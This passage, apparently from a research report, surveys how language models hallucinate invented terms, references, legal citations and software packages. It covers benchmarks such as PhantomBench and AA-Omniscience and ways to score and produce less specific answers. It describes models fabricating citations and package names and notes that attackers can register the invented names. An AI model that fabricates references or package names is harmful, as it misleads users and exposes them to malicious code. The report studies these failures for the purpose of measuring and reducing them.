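All 13 models accepted the recombined names more often, perhaps partly because the parts of a scientific name carry information. When asked about the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei", a Claude model treated it as real, replying that it was a flowering plant native to Mexico and that this was about all it could confidently say. Botanists have given the name *brandegeei* to many real Mexican plants, so the model may have guessed the country from the name.

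The Gemma models refused every question about invented medicines, but they also refused questions about real ones, so a refusal in this test does not always show that a model recognized a fake.

Jung and Gonen used similar methods on a larger scale to build PhantomBench (June 2026), which contains 62,411 made-up terms and entities. They started from 17 lists of real ones:

1. To make a term, a program replaced about half the words in a real one, sometimes with a blend of two other words. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", from pieces of "enteric" and "macromolecule".
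2. To make an entity, the program joined a common phrase to a rarer one from the same category. "Battle for" and "Wagner" became "Battle for Wagner".
3. The program discarded any result that appeared even once in a huge collection of text.

This left 25,510 entities and 36,901 terms, three-quarters of which were derived from a single medical dataset. Jung and Gonen asked six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters about every term and entity. Any reply that a judge model didn't classify as an abstention counted as a hallucination. Hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

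Overall, the rate was 16.2% for questions about existence and 33.4% for questions about meaning. On two smaller sets of about 1,000 names each, Jung and Gonen also asked about dates and places. Averaging their published rates for the six models gives:

| Question | Invented terms | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 16% | 15% |
| When did it originate? | 19% | 23% |
| Where did it take place? | 26% | 30% |
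| What does it mean? | 36% | 31% |

The last three questions all presuppose that the thing exists. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning are especially hard because so many answers would be plausible, whereas a date has to be specific. A model can also build a definition from the words in the name, but those words rarely indicate a year.

The presupposition can't fully explain the errors, because models respond to it differently. Llama 3.1 8B accepted the existence of 14% of the invented terms but supplied a date for only 1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger commercial model, was wrong about invented entities 29% of the time, both when asked whether they existed and when asked what they meant. The gap between accepting that a term existed and supplying details about it was largest in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model. At its low reasoning setting, it accepted the existence of 4%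 of invented terms but defined 55% and gave a place for 73%.

Specialized training did not reliably reduce hallucination. SaulLM-7B, a model trained on legal text, hallucinated about 90% of the time when asked about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it was built on. But a medical version of Gemma hallucinated 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general version.

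Some of these errors are debatable. One of PhantomBench's made-up terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a model could sensibly interpret the term as skin inflammation caused by the drug, but PhantomBench would count that reply as a hallucination.

PhantomBench does not test cases like the New Zealand statute, where the thing exists and only its name is missing. A model that denied the existence of everything would get a perfect score but would wrongly tell users that New Zealand has no breach-reporting law. Three of the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

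### How current models compare

The best models of late 2026 know far more than those in the tests above, but they differ widely in what they do when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. The company describes it as a test of recall, so it measures what models remember rather than what they can look up. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones.

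The hallucination rate on this test is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The calculation excludes right answers. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong has a rate of 100%, because it never declined a question it couldn't answer. The test also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Readers can use the two figures together to work out how many answers were wrong.

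On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, and a net score (right minus wrong) of 46. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of the questions it didn't get right) of 11%. It therefore got about 59% right and 5% wrong, giving less than a quarter as many wrong answers as Fable. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

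The company also compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private parts of the test. The scores were almost identical, so the models do not seem to have gained an advantage by seeing the public questions during training.

A model that gets more answers right is not always more likely to decline the questions it can't answer. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 got slightly more answers right than Fable 5 (67.2% compared with 65.4%), but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the two changes cancelled out in the net score. For OpenAI's models, Artificial Analysis found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies have since released newer versions, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

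OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra is far lower. Fortune (2026) reported that the launch announcement in September first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and that OpenAI changed this to 2% later the same day. OpenAI also revised the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance.

The same model can have a rate of 2% on one measure and 51% on another. AA-Omniscience uses hard questions and divides the number of errors by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so its rates will always be higher than the same errors as a share of all answers. Its errors also include real names given where a different name was correct, so even Fable's 22% is not a rate of invented entities.

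### Invented references in published work

Test results don't show how many invented items reach readers, because people can check or delete what a model gives them. To estimate this for science, Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. They searched for each title in an index of scholarly works and matched 95.1% of the references. After they removed references to non-academic sources and corrected garbled titles, 1.54% remained unmatched. They then searched for those in Google Scholar.

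Some real references fail even this check, for instance because the source is obscure. The share of unmatched references was fairly steady until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier level as the normal rate of error and counted only the excess as invented. For example, if 1% of references had failed to match before ChatGPT and 1.4% failed afterwards, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented.

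| Archive | Main contents | Share invented, August 2025 | Number invented that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science and law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has the highest rate of invented references, about one in 52. PubMed Central has the largest number because it is so big, though that number is an estimate from a 10% sample of recent papers.

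Zhao and colleagues estimate a total of 146,932 invented references in these four archives for 2025. Their data ended in August, so they assumed that the trend continued for the rest of the year. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. They suggest that tools that search the web and compile references automatically may have contributed. Growing use of chatbots could also outweigh any improvement in the models.

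The comparison with earlier years can't show that a model invented any particular reference, and anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. But other evidence points to language models. Papers whose abstracts contained more signs of AI writing also had more invented references, and the correlation between the two across arXiv's fields was 0.44.

These shares are far below the rates in tests because most references in papers don't come from a chatbot, and authors catch some of the invented ones. The rest are spread across many authors rather than coming mostly from a few careless ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The typical affected paper has one or two false references among many real ones, which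 makes the false ones harder to spot.

Authors who cited invented work tended to be less experienced. Before 2023, senior authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers than senior authors on similar papers without them. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. By 2025, both groups were publishing about the same amount. Papers with fewer authors also had higher rates of invented references.

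### Who gets the credit and what gets through

Invented references often name real people. Zhao and colleagues compared the names in invented references with those in real references from the same month and field. The names in invented references were 22% less likely to match a real researcher, but the researchers they did match had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have a male name.

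We would expect this if models fill in missing names with those that appear most often alongside a subject in their training data. In papers with invented references, the real references also favoured prominent authors, more than in similar papers without invented references. Chatbots probably suggested some of these real references too.

Moderators and reviewers remove only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and found that the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high as in accepted manuscripts. The moderators don't routinely check references, so they were probably reacting to other signs of poor quality. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references got through.

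Peer review removed an even smaller share. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Rates were lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and higher in the least influential tenth, with no steady trend in between.

The audit checks only whether a title exists, so it misses wrong authors, wrong identifiers and real papers that don't support the claim. It can also miss invented titles, because in the Google Scholar step Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if several papers cited the same title, and authors can copy an invented title from one another. Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of works that Google Scholar lists only because someone has cited them. As these listings become more common, finding a title in a search becomes less reliable as proof that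 the work exists.

Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, examined fewer papers but checked more of each reference. They used a program to flag suspicious references at four computing conferences, then checked those by hand. In the 2021 proceedings they found no nonexistent titles and no references in which most of the authors were wrong. In the 2025 proceedings they found 38 nonexistent or reworded titles, in 13 of 353 papers, and 46 references in which most of the authors were wrong. The two 2025 counts overlap, because a wholly invented work has no correct authors.

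One of the nonexistent papers did appear on ResearchGate, where anyone can post research. Somebody had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline, with empty figures and bullet points instead of paragraphs. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers disclosed using it for references, so Bienz and colleagues can't prove where the errors came from. Their count excludes misspellings and small differences in author lists.

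They expect wholly invented references to disappear as models improve, because they could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce one. Instead, its references consistently contained extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs. If this prediction is right, counts of invented references based on titles will fall even if many references are still wrong.

### Court filings and software packages

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, lawyers who submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations faced sanctions of more than $110,000.

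The tracker's total needs confirmation because the same article gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience, whereas Artificial Analysis lists 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. But the problem also affects large firms. *The New York Times* reported in April 2026 that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading US law firm, had blamed AI for errors in a court filing.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database misses fake citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers corrected before a judge ruled on them. It also grows when judges and opposing lawyers check more carefully. Without knowing how many filings they checked, we can't turn the count into a rate.

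Invented names are a security risk in software. Programmers often use packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from a public registry. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models called for did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

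An attacker can register one of these names and publish harmful code under it, which a programmer may then install on a model's recommendation. This works best if models keep inventing the same name, and they often do. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced an invented package, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts. Repeating a prompt is therefore a weaker safeguard for packages than Naser's results suggest it is for references.

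The figures come from a test, so they don't show how many programmers tried to install a package that didn't exist. Checking names against a registry also misses any invented name that an attacker has registered.

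## How can a test give fair credit to a less specific answer?

Suppose a test includes the question "Who wrote the novel *The Golden Gate*?", and a model that can't recall the name Alistair MacLean answers "a Scottish novelist". The answer is true and rules out nearly everyone who could have written the book, yet most factual tests give it no more credit than "I don't know". A fairer test needs a list of the less specific answers that are true, and a way to measure how informative each one is.

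### How common tests mark a partial answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines three marks for replies to SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. A reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even if it is hedged. It is "not attempted" if it is incomplete but doesn't contradict the reference answer.

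AA-Omniscience, the test of recall from Artificial Analysis, has a fourth mark, "partially correct". Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, reserve it for replies that are accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail. In both tests another language model does the marking, and its instructions include examples like these:

| Test | Reference answer | Reply | Mark |
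|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Malia and Sasha, as the names of Barack Obama's children | He has two children | Not attempted |
| SimpleQA | The same | He has three children | Incorrect |
| SimpleQA | The same | Malia | Incorrect |
| SimpleQA | The same | Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Incorrect |
| SimpleQA | 120,000 citations | More than 50,000 | Not attempted |
| AA-Omniscience | 24.8 million Btu, the heat in a ton of coke | 25 | Partially correct |
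| AA-Omniscience | Version 1.5.0 of a software library | 1.5 | Incorrect |
| AA-Omniscience | Carl Ginet | I don't know, but it could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet | Not attempted |

The first two rows show that a less specific answer on SimpleQA never helps and can hurt, because it counts the same as not answering if it is true and as an error if it is false. "Malia" alone is marked incorrect, presumably because it implies that there is no other child.

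The extra mark for partially correct answers in AA-Omniscience changes little, because these answers count the same as refusals in the net score, the accuracy figure and the hallucination rate. "A Scottish novelist" might not even count as partially correct, because it isn't nearly complete. Section and version numbers must match exactly, so a model that gave only "the Privacy Act 2020" when asked for the act and section could be marked wrong.

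SimpleQA's summary score also favours guessing over a coarser answer. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n not attempted, it is:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

A guess raises the F-score when its chance of being right is more than about half the current score. A model with an F-score of 40% can therefore raise its score by replacing "a Scottish novelist" with any name that has more than about a 20% chance of being right.

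Haas, Yona and colleagues cleaned up the test in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) but kept the three marks. They gave numerical questions an explicit range of acceptable answers, and corrected reference dates that were too precise or not precise enough for the question. They also had the marking model grade the same replies ten times to find inconsistent grades. One such reply was about how long a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. It said that the show gives no exact figure but makes clear that it was a very long time, and the grades differed on whether this was an attempt. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, still uses the three marks.

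### Listing answers from fine to coarse

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, built GRANOLA-EQ, a test that accepts less specific answers. They took an existing set of questions about people, places and works, and looked up a short description of each answer in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They then had a language model use the description to list correct answers from the most specific to the least. The test has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. For the author of *The Golden Gate*, the answers are "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist".

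A reply counts as accurate if it matches any answer on the list. It also gets a score for informativeness:

informativeness = e^(−λ(k − 1))

Here k is the position of the matching answer and λ sets how quickly the credit falls. If λ is 0.5, "Alistair MacLean" scores 1, "a Scottish novelist" 0.61 and "a novelist" 0.37.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tried keeping one reference answer and giving credit for similar meaning, using an automatic measure called BLEURT. The scores barely separated true but less specific answers, which averaged 0.28, from wrong ones, which averaged 0.26. Specific right answers averaged 0.83. If the reference answer is "Alistair MacLean", then "a Scottish novelist" and "Agatha Christie" are both unlike it, so the score doesn't show which of them is true.

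The lists are fairly reliable. In a manual check of 124 questions, every listed answer was true, although 9% had a problem with the order, such as "a public university in Utah" after "a public university". An answer's position on the list is a less reliable measure of how much information it gives, because the language model decided how many steps each list has. A step can be as small as from a town to its county or as large as from Friedrich Hayek to "an economist". The answer "England" appears hundreds of times at different positions, so its credit would vary from question to question.

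### Scoring a date by how much it narrows the range

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, measure the size of each step instead. For dates, they start from a range of 1,000 years and calculate how far an answer narrows it:

gain = log(R₀ / R) / log(R₀ / R*)

R₀ is the starting range, R is the range that the answer leaves open, and R* is the range left by the most specific possible answer, which is one day. Because the score is logarithmic, each tenfold narrowing of the range adds about 0.18. Naming the century earns 0.18, the decade 0.36, the year 0.54 and the exact day 1.

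A correct answer scores its gain, a refusal scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1 however specific it is. If p is the chance that the answer is right, its expected score is:

expected score = p × gain − (1 − p)

Suppose a model is unsure when someone was born. It is 30% confident of the day, 90% confident of the year and 99% confident of the century:

| Answer | Range left open | Gain | Confidence | Expected score |
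|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 1/365 of a year | 1.000 | 30% | 0.30 × 1.000 − 0.70 = −0.40 |
| A year | 1 year | 0.539 | 90% | 0.90 × 0.539 − 0.10 = 0.39 |
| A century | 100 years | 0.180 | 99% | 0.99 × 0.180 − 0.01 = 0.17 |
| "I don't know" | 1,000 years | 0 | | 0 |

The model does best by giving the year. The full date would be the better answer only if the model were more than 69% confident of the day.

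The formula also requires more confidence for vaguer answers. Answering scores better than staying silent only if p is greater than 1/(1 + gain), which is 50% for a day, 65% for a year and 85% for a century. This makes sense because a vaguer answer gives less information for the same risk of misleading someone.

For places, Ellinger and Groh count cities instead of years. Their data contains 1,092 cities, and naming the right country narrows these to 32 on average, which gives a gain of 0.505.

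Several choices in this score are open to question. For example, the starting range of 1,000 years is too wide if the user already knows the person was a twentieth-century footballer. With a starting range of 100 years, naming the century would be worth nothing, and the gain for naming a year would fall from 0.54 to 0.44.

The penalty for errors can also change which model scores higher. When Ellinger and Groh scored errors at −1, their training raised the scores of three of the four models on places. When they scored errors at 0, the same training lowered all four models' scores.

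Some true answers also lose points. If Wikidata records only the year of someone's birth, a model that gives the correct day scores −1, because nobody can check the extra detail against the reference.

Their system also can't evaluate answers of the form "either A or B", so these earn no credit for narrowing the possibilities. The formula itself could handle them. "Either 1879 or 1880" leaves two years open, which would be a gain of 0.49, only slightly less than for a single year. The difficulty is writing a program that recognizes lists of candidates and works out what they have in common.

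### Scoring a claim by how many things it fits

Dates and cities come with natural units, but most facts don't. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, therefore measure a claim by counting the things it could be about. They take the name out of "Alan Turing was born in London" and ask how many people were born in London, out of all people:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that kind)

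Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England:

- Born in London: 1 − log(20,313) / log(12,352,844) ≈ 0.39
- Born in England: 1 − log(135,340) / log(12,352,844) ≈ 0.28

The answer "London" scores higher than a less specific answer because it fits fewer people. A claim that fits only one person scores 1, and "Alan Turing was a person" scores 0 because everyone is a person.

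Wikidata covers mostly notable people, so these counts are far from the true ones. For 500 claims, Goren and colleagues compared the scores with ones based on counts that an AI agent had researched on the web. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75 and differed by 0.135 on average. That is slightly more than the difference between the scores for London and England, so the measure is better for comparing whole texts than for comparing two similar claims.

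Goren and colleagues score a longer text by splitting it into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and adding up the claims' scores. Removing exact duplicates may not prevent double counting. A biography that says both "born in London" and "born in England" could score 0.67 for its subject's birthplace, although the second claim adds nothing to the first.

### Plotting errors against information

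A method that makes answers less specific usually has a setting for how cautious to be. Each setting results in some coverage, which is how much of the original information is left, and some risk, which is the share of the remaining claims that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage over all the settings.

The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better:

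AURC = ∫₀¹ R(φ) dφ

R(φ) is the risk at coverage φ, so the area is the average risk across all levels of coverage. Suppose 30% of the claims in a draft are wrong, and a method can reduce this to 10% while keeping half the information, and to nearly zero while keeping almost none. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.125. If the method removed claims at random, about 30% of the remaining claims would be wrong at every level of coverage, and the area would be about 0.30.

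The average includes settings that few people would choose, such as keeping only 5% of a biography. A method with a lower area can still be worse at the level of detail a particular user wants, so it helps to see the curve as well.

### When an empty answer wins

A test that gives credit for less specific answers must not give credit for answers that are true but uninformative, such as "*The Golden Gate* was written by an author."

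Ellinger and Groh tested for the problem on questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels. Answers to these questions have no common scale, as years or cities do, so Ellinger and Groh ranked the replies. They ranked correct answers above refusals and refusals above wrong answers, and they ranked the more specific of two correct answers higher. They then compared each model's replies with fixed replies such as "an author" and "someone", which they always counted as correct.

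The fixed replies won more comparisons than they lost against every model, both before and after training to adjust specificity. A trained version of Qwen3.5-9B came closest, winning 33% of its comparisons and losing 48%, with nearly all the rest tied. Before training, the smallest model won 7%.

This happens because ranking ignores how much better one answer is than another. "Alistair MacLean" gets one win over "an author", which also gets one win over a wrong name. A score based on information would give "an author" no credit, just as the date score gives none for naming the right millennium.

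Yona, Aharoni and Geva have a useful rule that an answer is trivial if someone could produce it from the question with the name blanked out. "Earth" is a trivial answer to "Where was X born?" because it is right for everyone. In their manual check, 6% of cases had trivial answers, including "a music label" as an answer to which music label represents a singer.

The rule doesn't catch answers that are easy to guess from the name. As they point out, a model could answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name and often be right. A test could correct for this by measuring how often a guesser who sees only the name gets the coarse answer right, and giving credit only for doing better than that.

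Risk-coverage curves have a milder form of the problem. If three of ten claims are wrong, deleting one of the wrong claims leaves two errors among nine, a risk of 22%. Replacing it with "she was a person" leaves two errors among ten, a risk of 20%, with the same coverage. Weighting each claim by its information when calculating risk would remove this advantage.

However, saying that something exists is uninformative only if the question has already established that it does. If a model has to judge whether a single US statute requires all companies to report data breaches, "there is one" and "there isn't one" are both informative answers.

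### Do people agree on which answer is more specific?

Scoring answers by rank requires someone to decide which of two answers is more specific. Ellinger and Groh asked two people to compare how specific the replies were in 200 pairs, ignoring whether the replies were true. The two agreed on 68% of the pairs, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A city is easy to rank against its country, but it is harder to decide whether "a Canadian actress" is more specific than "someone he met in Toronto".

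A program can also make the comparison. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure that needs no reference answer. A language model places general concepts near the centre of a space and specific ones near the edge, and a second program converts an expression's position into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more general. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" 55, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" 82.

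Granuscore put 89% of pairs from the same GRANOLA-EQ list in the right order. Counting words got 52% right, about the same as chance, since "a Scottish novelist" has more words than "Alistair MacLean" but is less specific. On the models' own replies, Ellinger and Groh found that word count did better than Granuscore, matching the final human judgments for 64% of the pairs that people could rank, compared with 58%. Combining the two matched 70%, and a language model acting as judge matched 75%.

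Full sentences can contain details that short answers on a list don't, which may be why length helped. Granuscore measures only how specific the wording is, so "Tony Hawk was born in Paris" would also get a low score, although it is false.

### What a detail is worth depends on the user

None of these measures accounts for why someone is asking. Goren and colleagues say that legal and medical uses need their own measures of information and risk. The exact matching in AA-Omniscience seems harsh for a general question, but it suits a lawyer who has to cite a section.

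To see how much this matters, take a model that is 30% confident of the section that requires New Zealand companies to report data breaches, 85% confident of the act and 99% confident that a statute exists. Suppose each error costs 1 point and three users value correct answers as follows:

| User | Value of section, act, existence | Expected scores | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager deciding whether to report a breach | 1, 0.9, 0.8 | −0.40, 0.62, 0.78 | A statute exists |
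| A researcher who will look up the law | 1, 0.7, 0.1 | −0.40, 0.45, 0.09 | The Privacy Act 2020 |
| A lawyer who can only use the exact section | 1, 0, 0 | −0.40, −0.15, −0.01 | "I don't know" |

These values are invented, but any single score for the three replies would also depend on chosen values. A test could state the user's purpose in the question and score the reply accordingly, or it could publish results for several sets of values.

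### A test for things that exist but that the model can't name

SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and GRANOLA-EQ mix questions where the model has the name with questions where it doesn't, and a wrong answer doesn't show which kind it was. To test how a model handles known-unknown entities, researchers would need questions where the thing certainly exists and the model certainly has no access to its name.

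The most reliable way to get test items that a model can describe but not name would be to train a small model on documents about real statutes, books or court cases after removing every mention of their names. Researchers would then know exactly which properties the model had seen, and any name it gave would be made up. For a commercial model, they could instead describe something too recent to be in its training data, such as a court case filed last week, and ask about it. The case must have a docket number, but the model would have no way of knowing it.

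For older facts, test designers could check whether the model has stored a name by letting it think, asking several times and offering the right name among similar ones. If the model reliably picks the right name, it has probably stored the name but has trouble recalling it, and that question belongs in a separate group.

Each question would need a list of true replies, including broader categories, descriptions, short lists of candidates and placeholders. A reply should earn credit only for the correct information it adds to the question. For a question about a New Zealand statute that requires breach reports, repeating that requirement should earn nothing, but adding the correct threshold of serious harm should earn something.

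The test would also need questions that call for other kinds of answer. Some should ask for names the model knows well, so that needless vagueness loses points. Others should ask about things that don't exist, such as the single US statute, or that nobody can name, such as the author of *Beowulf*. Without these questions, a model could score well by replying to everything, "There is one, but I can't name it."

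## Can uncertain details be replaced after an answer is drafted?

A model will often write someone's full birth date even when it has high confidence in the year but not the day. Developers could train it to give only the year, or they could leave the model unchanged and use a program to correct its output, either by comparing several answers or by editing a single draft.

### Keeping what several answers share

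In the paper that introduced GRANOLA-EQ, Yona and colleagues proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG). DRAG samples several answers to the same question, with enough randomness for them to differ. A language model then writes the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common.

When asked for the birth date of the economist Mark Bils, ChatGPT gave answers that included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. Suppose two more attempts gave January 9 and October 3 of the same year. A majority vote would have no winner, because all five dates are different. DRAG would return "1958", which is correct.

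If the fifth attempt had given 1959 instead, the answer would have had to be something like "the late 1950s". A single stray sample can therefore make the answer much less specific. Taking more samples, or making them more random, produces vaguer answers that are more often true.

On GRANOLA-EQ, Google's PaLM 2-M got half the questions wrong when it answered normally. It got a little over a third wrong when it was allowed to say "I don't know", and about the same share wrong with DRAG. With the "I don't know" option, it declined about 20% of the questions and gave true but less specific answers to about 5%, whereas with DRAG it declined 7% and gave such answers to 20%.

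The larger PaLM 2 model's rate of exact answers fell steeply as the subjects became more obscure. When the model used DRAG and correct but coarser answers also counted, its accuracy levelled off. Yona and colleagues conclude that models still know coarser facts about obscure subjects, though coarse answers are also easier to guess.

DRAG suits questions with one short answer. A biography may contain fifty claims, and five versions of it won't all cover the same ones.

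### Editing a draft one claim at a time

For longer texts, Goren and colleagues developed selective abstraction, which replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones. One of their examples is the sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897." The method has four stages, and the same model does the writing in all of them:

1. **Draft.** The model answers the user's request as usual.
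2. **Split.** It breaks the draft into atomic claims: Earhart was American, she was an aviator, and she was born on July 24, 1897.
3. **Abstract.** It gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 100. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a ladder of vaguer versions and scores those too. The program keeps the most specific version that scores above the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
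4. **Rebuild.** The model turns the selected claims back into connected prose.

Suppose the model is sure of Earhart's nationality and profession but gives the date a score of only 60. Its ladder might look like this, with made-up scores:

| Version | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Born on July 24, 1897 | 60 |
| Born in July 1897 | 72 |
| Born in 1897 | 91 |
| Born in the 1890s | 96 |
| Born in the 19th century | 99 |

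With a threshold of 85, the sentence becomes "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born in 1897", and with a threshold of 95, "in 1897" becomes "in the 1890s". The full date was right, so here the edit would remove a true detail because the model's confidence in it was below the threshold.

The ladder works only if each version follows from the one before. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps by hand and found that in 96.2% of them, the new version was less specific than the previous one and implied by it. Most of the other steps changed a different part of the claim.

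### How editing compares with the alternatives

They tested the method on GPT-5.2, two open models from OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) and two from Alibaba (Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-4B). The models wrote 183 biographies for a test called FactScore and answered 76 questions from LongFact, which covers 38 subjects. A program then searched Wikipedia for support for each claim and marked the claim false if it found none, so some claims marked false may be true but missing from Wikipedia.

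The simplest of the seven alternatives deleted doubtful claims instead of rewriting them. Selective abstraction's area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was on average 20.68% smaller than deletion's on FactScore and 13.24% smaller on LongFact. The largest improvement was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2's biographies. Another alternative let the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without a ladder. Selective abstraction improved on it by only 7.13% and 8.28%, so free rewriting provides much of the benefit.

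The other five alternatives each produce a single text rather than a curve. Goren and colleagues compared each one with selective abstraction at the setting that kept the same amount of information. The table shows how many percentage points higher each alternative's share of false claims was, averaged over the five models.

| Alternative | FactScore | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a level of detail that fits the model's uncertainty | 12.0 | 9.6 |
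| Ask the model to revise its whole draft once | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| Ask it to revise the draft four times | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Chain-of-verification, in which the model checks its own draft | 15.6 | 20.6 |
| DRAG, using five complete responses | 16.2 | 26.1 |

The result in the first row matters most in practice, because anyone can add such a request to a prompt. Goren and colleagues also tried prompts that told the models to include only information they were at least 10%, 50% or 90% confident about. The three thresholds gave similar results, and errors did not fall consistently as the threshold rose. They tested this on only two models and 36 people. The DRAG result is less informative, because Yona and colleagues designed DRAG for short answers.

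### Editing against evidence

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, apply a similar idea to agents, which retrieve documents and use tools. Their method, compositional selective specificity, scores each claim by how well the evidence supports it. It can only keep the claim, replace it with one coarser version, or leave it out. If the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but not when, the method can keep the city and remove the year.

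They tested it on GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact questions, which contained 11,705 claims. A supported claim earned 1 point in its original form and 0.6 in its coarser form. An omitted claim earned nothing, and an unsupported one lost a point. Utility is the average score over all claims, and retention is the average score ignoring whether the claims are supported.

| Policy | Remaining claims with support | Retention | Utility |
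|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the draft alone | 92.3% | 1.000 | 0.846 |
| Accept or reject whole answers | 98.3% | 0.629 | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 98.8% | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Edit, with fixed thresholds | 99.3% | 0.863 | 0.852 |
| Edit, with calibrated thresholds | 98.7% | 0.938 | 0.913 |
| Edit, knowing which claims have support | 100% | 0.936 | 0.936 |

The calibrated version did best among the methods that could work in practice, but it only slightly outperformed deletion. The published totals imply that it made only about 260 claims coarser and left out 620. It kept almost exactly as many claims unchanged as deletion did, so its whole advantage came from those 260. The fixed thresholds were too cautious and made about 2,100 claims coarser.

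GPT-5.4's drafts had few unsupported claims, which limits how much any editor can improve them. The comparison also depends on the 0.6 points given for a coarser claim, a value Huang and colleagues chose themselves.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold of 85 does not ensure that 85% of the remaining claims are true, because a model's scores may be badly calibrated. Conformal methods set the threshold using a calibration set, a sample of questions for which people have already checked the model's claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses this approach to limit how often an answer contains anything false.

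Their program makes an answer progressively less specific until it is safe, for example by replacing Abraham Lincoln's exact birthplace with "in Kentucky". They call this backing off, and the calibration set determines how far to go:

1. For each calibration question, find the lowest safe threshold, meaning that every claim left in the answer is true at that threshold and at all higher ones.
2. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest.
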